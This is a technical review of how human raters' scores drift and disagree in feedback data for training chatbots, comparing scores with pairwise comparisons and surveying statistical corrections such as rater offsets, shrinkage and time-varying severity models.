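Having people rate the same items again shows more directly how stable their ratings are. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) collected feedback on a robot task from two groups of crowdworkers, one giving numerical scores and the other only positive or negative verdicts. The group giving scores was less consistent when labelling the same data again. Yu and colleagues still found that scores can help learning if the learning system handles them properly.

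Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for a similar instability in two existing data sets about chatbots. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent) were inconsistent.

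Some of these differences are legitimate. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses, and a person may well prefer one response to another. The PRISM figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. The reported average difference across all the pairs is 23.7 points, which would require the 136 inconsistent pairs to differ by about 59 points on average, even if all the others differed by almost 15. An appendix gives a count of 43,933 pairs at the same level of similarity, 55 percent of them inconsistent. That larger pool probably includes many different responses to the same prompt.

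The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of the pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other, so people should have rated them differently. In the other three, one researcher judged the two prompts to be equivalent:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm ratings | Differed by more than 15 points | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
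| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 11% | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 37% | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 42% | 24% |

For the app, the two averages are almost the same, so individual differences mostly cancelled out. For the reactor, people rated one wording 15 points higher on average. More ratings would not remove this difference. The wording itself may have caused it, or people may have thought that one request really was more dangerous.

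Across these three pairs, 29 percent of the rating pairs differed by more than 15 points, and 17 percent differed by more than 30. Ordinary noise could explain the first figure but not the second. If each rating contained independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, two ratings of the same item would differ by more than 15 points in 29 percent of cases, but by more than 30 in only 3 percent. So most people were fairly consistent, and a minority of ratings were very far apart.

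To find out why ratings differ, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 PRISM cases in which the same person had scored the same response from the same chatbot twice, at least 15 points apart. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 cases as "non-attitudes", in which the person had no real preference to report. They attributed 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot, four to measurement problems such as not reading the response, and one to a genuine but unsettled opinion.

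These proportions describe only large disagreements, because the researchers selected cases with large gaps between scores. They do not show how often people give an identical response a different score. The classification also depends partly on the topic of the conversation. The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to prefer one score to another. But a context effect or drift could also change someone's score for a greeting.

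Inattention could also explain the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items, and that inconsistency varies with wording and content. This makes it unlikely that a few careless people account for all of it. It does not rule out brief lapses, because a person can pass an attention check and still skim the next response. People may also read a greeting less carefully than a difficult question, so inattention could explain why inconsistency varies with content.

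These results don't show whether ratings drift, because the analysis uses only the size of each difference between ratings, not its sign. To tell drift from noise, researchers would have to keep the sign and record how much time passed between the ratings.

### Who counts as inconsistent

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6 percent of the PluriHarms prompts. They did not base this on repeated items. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater:

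inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within a theme / expected variance in random sets of the same rater's ratings

A low ratio means that someone gives similar ratings to all prompts on a theme, but those prompts can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A person who rates a question about the warning signs of self-harm at 5 and a request for methods at 95 may be judging carefully, yet they get a higher ratio than someone who rates every prompt about self-harm at 95. The ratio may therefore partly reflect whether a person judges the particular request or its topic.

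This could also explain why raters with below-median ratios gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, since people who consider a whole topic dangerous would give high ratings with little variation. Ghafouri and colleagues instead interpret the difference as evidence that inconsistency makes judgements more permissive.

The changed verdicts come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The 18.6 percent could be 17 changes among about 91 prompts or all 28 changes among about 150, so it is unclear which comparison it describes. Since leaving out the more consistent raters also changed verdicts, a change does not by itself show that the new verdict is better.

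Ghafouri and colleagues did not compare reward models trained with and without the inconsistent raters' data, and they describe the effect on reward models as an open question.

### From drift to the trained policy

No study appears to have added a known drift to ratings, or measured drift with repeated items, and then reported how well the trained policy performed. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) comes close. It varies how often simulated teachers give correct advice. Learners did better with more consistent teachers, but more frequent advice made little difference. When the advice was mostly bad, more of it slightly reduced the learner's reward. However, these teachers made mistakes at a constant rate, whereas drift would change their standard over time.

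In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) test how a remedy for drift affects trained policies. They used scores between −1 and 1 that 50 people had given live while watching programs learn three simple games, for five or ten minutes each. They suspect that people at first reward a program for merely exploring and later expect it to pursue the goal. As evidence, they present maps that place similar-looking moments of play close together, and neighbouring moments often have very different scores. The maps do not show when people gave the scores, so noise or delayed reactions could produce the same picture.

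Their method compares only scores from the same five seconds, on the assumption that a person's standard hardly changes in that time. A slow change in the offset therefore has almost no effect on the comparisons. Each five-second window contains ten scores, which make 45 pairs. Two scores that differ by less than 5 percent of the scale count as a tie.

When the feedback was high-quality, policies trained this way did better than those trained by regression on the raw scores. A version that combined many people's reward models worked well more generally, and in the harder games it outperformed rewards designed by experts.

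We would expect this result if drift had been harming the regression. But the new method also turns ten scores into 45 comparisons and ignores small differences, so it might have done better even if nobody's standard had changed. It also never directly compares early play with late play, so it can only estimate the program's improvement over the session from many small comparisons.

*Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) describes a rating interface meant to keep each person's standard steady. It shows four earlier clips, with the person's scores for them, next to each new clip, and the person can revise those scores. In a test with a few users, about 300 scores were enough to train a simulated robot to press a button. The old scores may help people remember their standard, but they may also act as anchors.

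In their simulated experiments, White and colleagues and Kharyal and colleagues both generate ratings by comparing a clip's true return with a set of thresholds. Researchers could easily add drift by raising the thresholds as the learner improves. Any loss in the final policy's performance, compared with a run with fixed thresholds, would measure the harm from drift.

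## Whether comparing items avoids the problem

Developers can try to avoid drifting scores by asking people to compare answers instead of scoring them. Comparisons give a learner a steadier signal than scores do if two premises are true. The first is that a rater's offset applies to both answers, so it should cancel when the rater compares them. The second is that people find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to say how good each one is.

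### How the offset cancels

In the working model, leaving out noise, a rater's scores for answers A and B differ by

(offset + slope × impression of A) − (offset + slope × impression of B) = slope × (impression of A − impression of B)

Comparing two answers removes the rater's offset, and a positive slope cannot change which answer scores higher. A rater who becomes stricter between Monday and Thursday, or starts to avoid the ends of the scale, will still prefer the same answer.

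The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into rewards. If r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, then

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

If A has a reward of 6 and B has a reward of 5, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is 73 percent. Adding a constant *c* to both rewards multiplies every exponential by exp(*c*), which cancels, so rewards of 106 and 105 give the same probability.

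Comparisons still introduce something like a slope, because the model infers the size of a reward difference from how reliably people choose. If tired raters picked A only 62 percent of the time, the fitted difference would fall from 1 to 0.5, even though their impressions of the answers had not changed. As with a slope in ratings, this scaling does little harm if it is the same for all prompts, but it distorts training if it varies between them.

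### Why researchers asked for comparisons

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, explained his reasons for using comparisons in an earlier post, *Optimizing with comparisons*. When he imagined scoring a program's action, his evaluation depended on what the program was capable of and what else it could have done. Scores would also have to be sensitive enough to reward small improvements yet extremely consistent with each other, and these requirements conflict. He expected comparisons to help most early in training, when all the outputs are bad.

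Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. People watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred, that the clips were equally good, or that they could not compare them. Each comparison took three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons mainly because, in their experience, people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. The paper gives no figures for this.

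Christiano and colleagues tested whether comparisons are easier to learn from than scores, using feedback that a computer generated from each task's true reward. On the robot tasks, a reward model fitted to comparisons worked much better than one fitted to the exact total reward of each clip. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. The computer's scores contained no human error, so the advantage on the robot tasks cannot come from avoiding drift. Christiano and colleagues think it arose because the size of the rewards varied widely, which made the totals hard to predict.

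Comparisons between clips with the same number of steps also leave open which constant to add to the reward, because adding *c* to every step raises both totals equally and does not affect the choice between them. But the constant matters when a robot can make an episode longer or shorter. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero. They also made all episodes equally long so that an early ending would not reveal information about the task, and the equal lengths made the constant harmless.

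### What can still change a choice

The cancellation works only for errors that affect both answers equally. People read one answer before the other, and this may favour one of them. In the Bradley-Terry model, such a position effect adds an amount *p* to the difference:

P(second answer wins) = σ(r₂ − r₁ + p)

When Wang and colleagues collected comparisons for HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6 percent of pairs and the first in 36.5 percent. The second answer also received the higher helpfulness score more often, in 39.3 percent of pairs compared with 33.9 percent for the first. Either stronger models had written more of the second answers, or the answer people read last made a stronger impression.

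Language models acting as judges can be far more sensitive to order. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 choose between two answers in both possible orders. They recorded a tie if its choice changed with the order, which happened for 47 percent of about 42,000 pairs. Presenting pairs in random order makes *p* favour each answer equally often, but the effect still adds noise.

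A change in a rater's criterion can reverse a choice, whatever the order of the answers. Suppose answer A deserves 8 for accuracy and 4 for tone, while answer B deserves 6 and 7. On Monday a rater gives accuracy 70 percent of the weight and prefers A, by 6.8 to 6.3. By Thursday the rater weighs the two equally and prefers B, by 6.5 to 6. This change affects comparisons as much as scores, and so do changes in raters' preferences under strain. Lambert adds that people's preferences can depend on framing and can even be circular. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce all three preferences.

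An anchor may influence a choice less than it influences a number, though Röseler and colleagues' two-choice experiment was too small to establish this.

There is good evidence that people judge the order of tones and lines more easily than their level. They can tell neighbouring items apart but cannot reliably label ten of them. The evidence is thinner for chatbot answers. Wang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.49 for the raw preferences and rose to 0.84 after they kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the pairs where even these were far apart. Dropping the pairs with no clear winner raised it to 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the helpfulness scores. So much of the agreement comes from discarding disagreement that these figures cannot show whether comparing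 was easier than scoring.

### When choices and numbers disagree

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that people often rank two gambles differently when they choose between them than when they price them. In each pair, one bet offered a better chance of winning and the other a larger prize. People who chose the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the other one. This pattern, known as a preference reversal, suggests that choices and numbers do not always express the same impression, because if they did, only noise would make the two orders differ.

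Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student about two such bets, which have almost the same expected value:

| Bet | Expected value in points | The student's three bids |
|---|---|---|
| A: 11/36 chance to win 1,600, otherwise lose 150 | 385 | 500, 650, 550 |
| B: 35/36 chance to win 400, otherwise lose 100 | 386 | 400, 400, 400 |

The student chose B over A all three times, yet every bid for A was higher than every bid for B, so random error is an unlikely explanation. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, whereas a choice has no such starting point. The student's bids for B fit this, since B can pay at most 400 points. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also report reversals among casino customers in Las Vegas.

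The conflict in this finding is between choices and prices, not between choices and ratings. Slovic and Lichtenstein had found in 1968 that the odds had the most influence on both people's choices and their ratings of how attractive a bet was, while the prices depended mainly on the payoffs. The finding still shows that the form of a question can change how much weight people give to each feature of an item, and correcting an offset or a slope would not undo that.

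Bansal and colleagues looked for a similar conflict in judgements of chatbot answers. One group of 13 people rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the same answers in pairs. For each of 500 pairs, the researchers combined the judgements of three people from each group and checked whether the ratings and the comparisons favoured the same answer.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
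| Same verdict, including ties in both | 40.6% |
| A tie in one, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and comparisons disagreed on about 60 percent of pairs, but in three quarters of those disagreements only one method produced a tie. Different people did the rating and the comparing, so some of the remaining disagreements must come from ordinary differences between people.

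In the paper's own data, one person's choices agreed with the majority choice of three others 62.7 percent of the time, counting half a point where only one side declared a tie. By the same rule, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1 percent of the time, so the two methods agreed about as well as people using the same method did. But the ratings and comparisons each combine three people, which should reduce noise and raise agreement, so the method may still have some effect, though probably a much smaller one than the 60 percent figure suggests.

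Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. They used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model, and people judged the chosen answers against those of a stronger model. When people judged by comparing, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings. A test that uses only comparisons may therefore exaggerate the benefit of training on them.

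### What a win leaves out

A comparison records which answer won but not by how much. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates this with two models and three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. The other has slightly better style on the remaining two, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far more valuable.

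Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can always find the best model from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Suppose one model is better on prompt 1 and another is better on prompt 2. Two developers could agree on this but disagree about which prompt matters more, so a different model could be best for each of them. Their comparisons would be identical, so any method would recommend the same model to both, and that model would be the wrong choice for one of them.

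The proof assumes that the better answer always wins. In the Bradley-Terry model it wins only most of the time, and how often it wins is meant to show how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum reply that almost everyone would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, and just as many might prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so the win rates can be the same even though the medical advice matters more. Most data sets also contain only one comparison of each pair, which is too few to measure how often an answer wins.

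One proposal is to ask people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. The offset still cancels, as in other comparisons, and the amount also records how strong the preference is. The amounts still depend on each person's slope, so they are then divided by that person's standard deviation. This removes lasting differences between people but not changes in one person's slope over time.

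In a small test, annotators judged the answers of two models that differed on only three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated payments favoured the model they preferred in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for training on choices alone. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases.

In full training on about 25,000 pairs, the methods produced the preferred answer almost equally often, in 51.6 and 51.1 percent of held-out cases. When Whitfill and Slocum gave more weight to pairs with higher payments, the payment method did better, at 56.7 percent against 52.8 percent. This test uses the same kind of judgement as the training, which may favour the payment method, as in Bansal and colleagues' evaluation. The annotators also never paid anything. Their stated payments are prices, and in the gambling experiments prices conflicted with choices.

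Christiano took the opposite view in his post. He was content to discard the strength of preferences, because a program trained on comparisons would settle on actions that no alternative reliably beats. That is reassuring if the program can improve each answer separately, but Whitfill and Slocum's objection applies when improving one answer makes another worse. They found signs of this in one training run, where the loss rose on 27 percent of prompts even though it fell overall.

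Comparisons also cannot place items on a common scale unless other comparisons or assumptions link them. If people compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D, adding 10 points to the scores of both C and D changes none of the predicted choices. Similarly, if people compare January's answers only with each other and June's only with each other, no amount of this data can show whether the answers improved without assumptions about which answers are alike.

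Developers can fix this by showing raters an old answer next to a new one. In the two-batch example, some answers from the early batch scored higher than better ones from the later batch. A rater who saw two such answers together would presumably choose the better one. Comparisons have an advantage over separate scores here, but only if developers arrange such pairs.

Comparing answers only to the same prompt leaves unknown how scores for different prompts relate. This is harmless when training a chatbot, because adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the differences between them. It matters when developers want to keep only answers above a certain quality, because scores must then be comparable across prompts. Wang and colleagues' best reward model, trained partly on comparisons, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on a standard test, and each score is meaningful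 only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

### Scores from reviewers who share no scale

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that raters' scores can be useful beyond the order they give, even when the raters' scales have nothing in common. In their model, each reviewer has an unknown response function, which can have any shape as long as that reviewer gives better papers higher scores.

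In the simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two papers, assigned at random. Neither reviewer compares the papers, so a method that uses only rankings can only guess which is better. Picking the higher-scored paper does not reliably help either. If one reviewer's scores are always above the other's, that reviewer's paper always wins, but it is the better paper only half the time.

Wang and Shah's method picks the higher-scored paper with a probability that grows with the gap *d* between the scores:

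P(pick higher-scored paper) = (1 + w(d)) / 2

Here *w* can be any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to but not including 1, such as w(d) = d/(1 + d). Wang and Shah (2020), in *Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings*, give an example in which the papers' true values are 4 and 7. Reviewer 1 would score them 1 and 5, and reviewer 2 would score them 6 and 8.

| Who reviews the better paper | Score of better paper | Score of worse paper | Gap | Chance of picking the better paper |
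|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 2 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 15/16 |
| Reviewer 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1/4 |

Both assignments are equally likely, so the method is right 59.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for always picking the higher score.

The method works for any two reviewers because of what happens when we add the better paper's lead over the worse one in the two assignments:

(8 − 1) + (5 − 6) = (5 − 1) + (8 − 6) = 6

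The middle expression contains each reviewer's own difference between the better and the worse paper. Both differences are positive by assumption, so the sum is always positive. If the higher score is misleading in one assignment, it must therefore be correct by a larger gap in the other. The method trusts large gaps more, so it gains more from the correct case than it loses from the misleading one:

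chance of success = ½ + [w(larger gap) − w(smaller gap)] / 4

If the higher score is correct in both assignments, the method does better still.

The theorem guarantees an advantage, but that advantage may be too small to be useful. If the gaps were 1,000 and 999, this choice of *w* would raise the chance of success by less than one in a million. In a simulation where one reviewer added a full point to values between 0 and 1, the method made about 9 percent fewer errors than guessing. When both reviewers reported the true values, it made about 25 percent fewer errors than guessing, whereas trusting the higher score would have made none.

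Wang and Shah extend the result to longer lists in which each reviewer scores two papers. Their method keeps each reviewer's ranking and uses the scores only to order neighbouring papers whose order the rankings don't determine. If all true orders are equally likely beforehand, it recovers the full order more often than any method based on rankings alone.

The method needs random assignment, because a generous reviewer who always received the worse paper could skew its result every time. Wang and Shah also had careful work such as peer review in mind. They warn that in quick online tasks, a person's scores may not even agree with their own ranking. Rating hundreds of chatbot answers a day may be closer to those tasks than to peer review.

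### Collecting both

Scores and comparisons lose different information, so developers can ask for both. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators saw a prompt with two answers and rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie. At least three people judged most pairs, and 7,118 pairs remained after Wang and colleagues removed those without a clear verdict.

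The preferences closely followed the differences in helpfulness scores, with a correlation of 0.90. This is not surprising, since the same person gave the scores just before choosing. Researchers can use this design to compare training methods on the same answers, but they can learn little about drift from it, because each person gives both scores and chooses within a few minutes.

Wang and colleagues tried three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. The regular version uses only which answer won. The margin version asks the winner's reward to lead by more when the preference is stronger. The scaled version multiplies the loss by the strength *m*, which is 1, 2 or 3:

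−m × log σ(reward of preferred answer − reward of other answer)

A strong preference therefore counts as much as three slight ones. The table gives the scores on RewardBench, where regression on helpfulness alone reached 93.0.

| Bradley-Terry version | Trained from scratch | Trained after regression on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

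Training on choices without their strengths worked less well here than training on ratings, but the scaled loss did almost as well as ratings. All three versions improved when training on comparisons started from the regression model, but only the scaled version then outscored regression alone. Wang and colleagues raised its score to 94.1 by moving the model's parameters further in the direction that training on comparisons had moved them.

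The gain from combining the two is less than a point without this last step. It also depends on the strength labels, and a label such as "much better" is itself a rating of the difference between two answers. An offset shared by both answers' scores cannot affect the label, but a rater can still become more or less willing to write "much better" over the weeks.

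## Correcting ratings before a learner uses them

Comparing two answers removes a rater's offset only within that pair, so developers who need scores comparable across prompts, raters or months still have to correct the scores. Every correction assumes that something has stayed the same, such as the average quality of the answers each rater received. If the assumption is false, the correction removes a real difference between answers along with the error.

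### What a design can hold fixed

A simple precaution is to show each rater the items in a different random order, so that growing strictness affects good and bad answers equally on average. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, point out that a competition takes place only once, in one order. They report that in figure skating, performing one place later raises a skater's percentile by 2 percent on average. Because a skater gets only one result, random order helps a skater less than it helps a reward model, which averages over many answers.

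Wang and Pananjady showed 240 online workers five circles, one at a time, to see how the order of items affects their scores. The workers put each circle into one of ten classes according to its size relative to all five, and could not change earlier answers. The two smallest circles scored lower the later they appeared, and the largest scored higher. Early scores were closer together, probably because people expected more extreme circles to follow and avoided the ends of the scale.

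Showing raters the full range before they start should reduce this caution. The preview has to stay the same, because under the range principle raters judge an answer by where it lies between the preview's two ends. If the preview runs from quality 0 to 8, an answer of quality 6 lies three quarters of the way up and scores 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the chatbot then improves and the developers switch to a preview that runs from 4 to 12, the same answer lies a quarter of the way up and scores 2. The new preview has removed the chatbot's improvement from the ratings. Showing only the two ends is also not enough, since it did not prevent context effects in the sugar experiment.

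In another of Wang and Pananjady's experiments, two groups of 25 people judged the same five large circles at the end of a series of ten. The large circles received an average score of 8.99 from people who had first seen five small circles, and 6.78 from people who had first seen the same large circles. Much of this gap is justified, because the task was to judge each circle relative to the whole series, so perfect answers would have averaged 8 in the first group and 5.5 in the second. But the second group's average for the large circles fell from 7.94 the first time to 6.78 the second, although the right answers were the same both times. A preview of the series could have prevented this fall.

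Adding categories to the scale is a less dependable remedy, since it reduced context effects in only some experiments.

Developers can also hide earlier scores, so that each rating depends only on the item and the rater. This discards useful information if the earlier score was a fair measurement. Suppose two raters have independent errors with variance 1. If the second rater sees the first score and reports the average of that score and their own, their rating has an error variance of only ½. But if the developers then average the two ratings, the first rater's error counts three times as much as the second's:

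variance with first score shown = (¾)² + (¼)² = 0.625

variance with first score hidden = (½)² + (½)² = 0.5

Showing the score improves the second rating but makes the average worse. Developers who intend to average should therefore hide it.

### Reference items

Reference items hold quality fixed by having people rate the same items again during the work. If the offset alone has changed, then

corrected rating = rating − (average rating of reference items now − their average rating at the start)

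With both good and poor reference items, developers can correct the slope too. Suppose a poor answer scored 3 and a good one 8 in January, and they score 3 and 6 in June. The gap has shrunk from 5 points to 3, so the slope is 0.6 times what it was. A June rating of 5 corresponds to

3 + (5 − 3)/0.6 ≈ 6.3

on January's scale.

A few reference items are not enough to measure a small drift. If each rating has noise with standard deviation *s*, and a person rates *m* reference items on two occasions, the estimated change in offset has a standard error of s × √(2/m). With s = 1, eight items give a standard error of 0.5 points and fifty give 0.2. Correcting a drift of 0.3 points with eight items would usually add more error than it removed.

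Reference items can also lead to wrong corrections when the rater's impression of them changes. If a rater learns to recognise a common factual error, they will give lower scores to reference answers that contain it. A correction that treats this as strictness will raise all the rater's scores, which partly cancels the effect of what the rater has learned. Raters who remember a reference answer may instead repeat its old score while their standard for new answers drifts, so the check will miss the drift.

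Wang and Pananjady think that occasionally giving graders calibration essays, and feedback when their scores deviate, is effective for large tests such as the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. Full-time graders see so many essays that they gradually learn the distribution, which changes slowly. A chatbot's responses may change too quickly during training for raters to learn their distribution.

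### Centring each rater

If nobody has planned reference items, developers can try to correct the scores afterwards. Centring removes each rater's offset, and standardising also removes the slope:

centred rating = rating − rater's average

standardised rating = (rating − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

Centring assumes that all raters received equally good items on average. Standardising also assumes that each rater's items varied equally in quality. Suppose rater A receives answers of quality 6, 7 and 8, rater B receives answers of quality 2, 3 and 4, and both report these values exactly. Subtracting each rater's mean gives both raters scores of −1, 0 and 1. A's worst answer now scores two points below B's best, although it is two points better.

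Standardising can also exaggerate noise. If a rater scores five almost identical answers, dividing by the small standard deviation makes chance differences as large as the real differences in another rater's scores.

When raters share some items, developers can estimate the offsets without assuming that everyone's items were equally good:

rating = item term + rater term + noise

If A had also scored B's best answer and given it a 4, the model would not need different terms for the two raters, and the correction would preserve the difference between their sets of answers. The raters don't all have to score the same item, as long as A shares items with B, B with C, and so on. But the model assumes that the gap between two raters is the same for every kind of item. This was not true of Zhang and Esposito's reviewers, who differed greatly on delays and hardly at all on frozen video.

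### A line for each rater, drawn towards the average

PEBS, the method that Raj applied to people's scores of chatbot answers, needs no shared items, because it fits a line that relates each person's ratings to a reward model's predictions. A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so PEBS moves each rater's offset and slope towards the average for all raters. Statisticians call this shrinkage:

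shrunk value = ω × rater's own value + (1 − ω) × average value

ω = variance between raters / (variance between raters + sampling variance of the rater's own value)

The weight ω is close to 1 when raters really differ and this rater has given many ratings, and close to 0 when the rater's own value could easily be due to chance. The variance between raters is the variance of the fitted values minus the part due to sampling error.

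In the PRISM data, Raj estimates that offsets vary between raters with a variance of 115.7 and slopes with a variance of 26.2. The noise has an estimated standard deviation of 23.5 points on the scale from 0 to 100. If predictions are centred for each rater, an offset estimated from *n* ratings has a sampling variance of 23.5²/n. For illustration, assume the predictions also have a variance of 1, so that the slope has the same sampling variance. Suppose a rater's line lies 20 points below the average line and has a slope of 2, while the average slope is 10.

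| Ratings from this person | Weight for offset | Shrunk offset | Weight for slope | Shrunk slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.51 | −10.2 | 0.19 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 0.81 | −16.1 | 0.49 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 0.95 | −19.1 | 0.83 | 3.4 |

After five ratings, PEBS accepts half of the apparent strictness but dismisses most of the flat slope as chance.

On PRISM, fitting a separate line for each person with shrinkage reduced the error in predicting held-out scores by 8.58 percent compared with one line for everybody. Without shrinkage, separate lines reduced it by 7.02 percent. Most of the benefit comes from knowing how high a person's ratings usually are, since shrunk offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46 percent. This part of the gain remained even when Raj shuffled the reward model's predictions so that they contained no information about quality.

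PEBS outperformed the common line once it had at least five ratings from a person. With about three ratings, it did worse. Lines fitted without shrinkage needed 20 ratings to match the common line. Predictions improved for 71.9 percent of raters and worsened for 28.1 percent. PEBS treats a person who has an unusual scale but has given few ratings too much like everyone else.

The offset also absorbs errors in the reward model. If a doctor asks medical questions that the chatbot answers well, and the reward model scores those answers too low, the doctor will seem lenient. Subtracting the offset would then remove a real difference in quality from the ratings.

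Because each line stays fixed, PEBS does not model drift. Someone who begins 10 points too lenient and ends 10 points too strict may get an offset of zero, which corrects neither half of their ratings. When Raj fitted the lines to earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, the gain was 7.55 percent. The uncertainty interval includes 8.58, so this test gives little sign of drift in PRISM, but it does not measure drift in people who rate for months.

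It is less clear how much PEBS improves a trained policy. A line with a positive slope cannot change which of two answers scores higher, and the reward model's accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3 percent. In one experiment, Raj used the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and trained new policies on them. Accuracy on pairs from new users rose by 8.8 percentage points for one language model and 12.9 for another. But with positive slopes, the uncorrected rewards would have put each person's answers in the same order, so the gain may come from replacing people's noisy choices with the reward model's rankings.

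In another experiment, training with the uncorrected reward collapsed once the policy had moved far enough from the original model, while training with the corrected reward did not. The difference could come from better calibration or from a change of scale, since a smaller slope has the same effect as a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model.

### Severity that changes from day to day

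To correct drift, the rater's term has to depend on time. Koren's model of film ratings did this for offsets and slopes. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, does it for examinations with a few ordered scores. For an essay that rater *r* marks in period *t*,

log (chance of score m / chance of score m − 1) = 1.7 × (ability − severity of r in period t − difficulty of step m for r)

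severity of r in period t = severity of r in period t − 1 + random change

Greater severity makes every higher score less likely. The step difficulties allow for raters who, for example, rarely give the top or bottom score. The typical size of the random change varies by rater, so the model can describe both stable and erratic raters.

PEBS draws an uncertain estimate towards other raters, whereas Uto's model draws it towards the same rater's severity in neighbouring periods. If a rater marked only ten essays on Wednesday, the model also uses their marks from Tuesday and Thursday to estimate how severe they were that day. This assumes that severity usually changes gradually. If new guidelines made everyone stricter overnight, the model could spread part of the jump over the surrounding days.

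Uto tested the model in simulations with 100 to 500 examinees, five or ten raters, and three or five periods. He compared it with a version that also estimated severity separately for each period but did not link the periods. Errors are in units of the standard deviation of ability.

| Raters per essay | Error in severity: unlinked, linked | Error in ability: unlinked, linked |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.244, 0.165 | 0.329, 0.322 |
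| Three | 0.336, 0.247 | 0.480, 0.467 |
| Two | 0.401, 0.277 | 0.569, 0.552 |

Linking the periods reduced the error in severity by about a third but the error in ability by only 2 to 3 percent. This is a considerable improvement for an examination board that wants to know which raters are drifting, but a small one for a developer who only wants better estimates of the items. The simulated data also came from Uto's own model, so severity changed in the way the linked version assumes.

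Uto also collected real marks from ten raters, who each marked 134 essays over four days in different random orders. Five more raters followed instructions, such as to become stricter every day. Since every rater marked every essay, a rater who became stricter would stand out against the others.

The model assumes that the distribution of abilities stays the same over time. If a chatbot's answers improve in June and people rate no older answers that month, the model will tend to attribute the higher scores to more lenient raters and so remove the improvement from the corrected ratings.

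### Undoing the influence of the previous item

Severity in a given period affects every item rated in it, whereas sequential effects change from one item to the next. In *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010) tried to remove these effects from people's ratings. In each of two experiments, 76 people judged the distance between two dots on a 10-point scale. Each of the ten distances matched one point on the scale, so the researchers knew the right answers and could measure exactly how much each correction reduced the error.

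| Correction | Reduction in error, experiment 1 | Reduction in error, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing each person's offset | 14.8% | 11.1% |
| Also undoing compression | a further 4.8% | a further 3.4% |
| Also undoing sequential effects | a further 5.0% | a further 4.1% |

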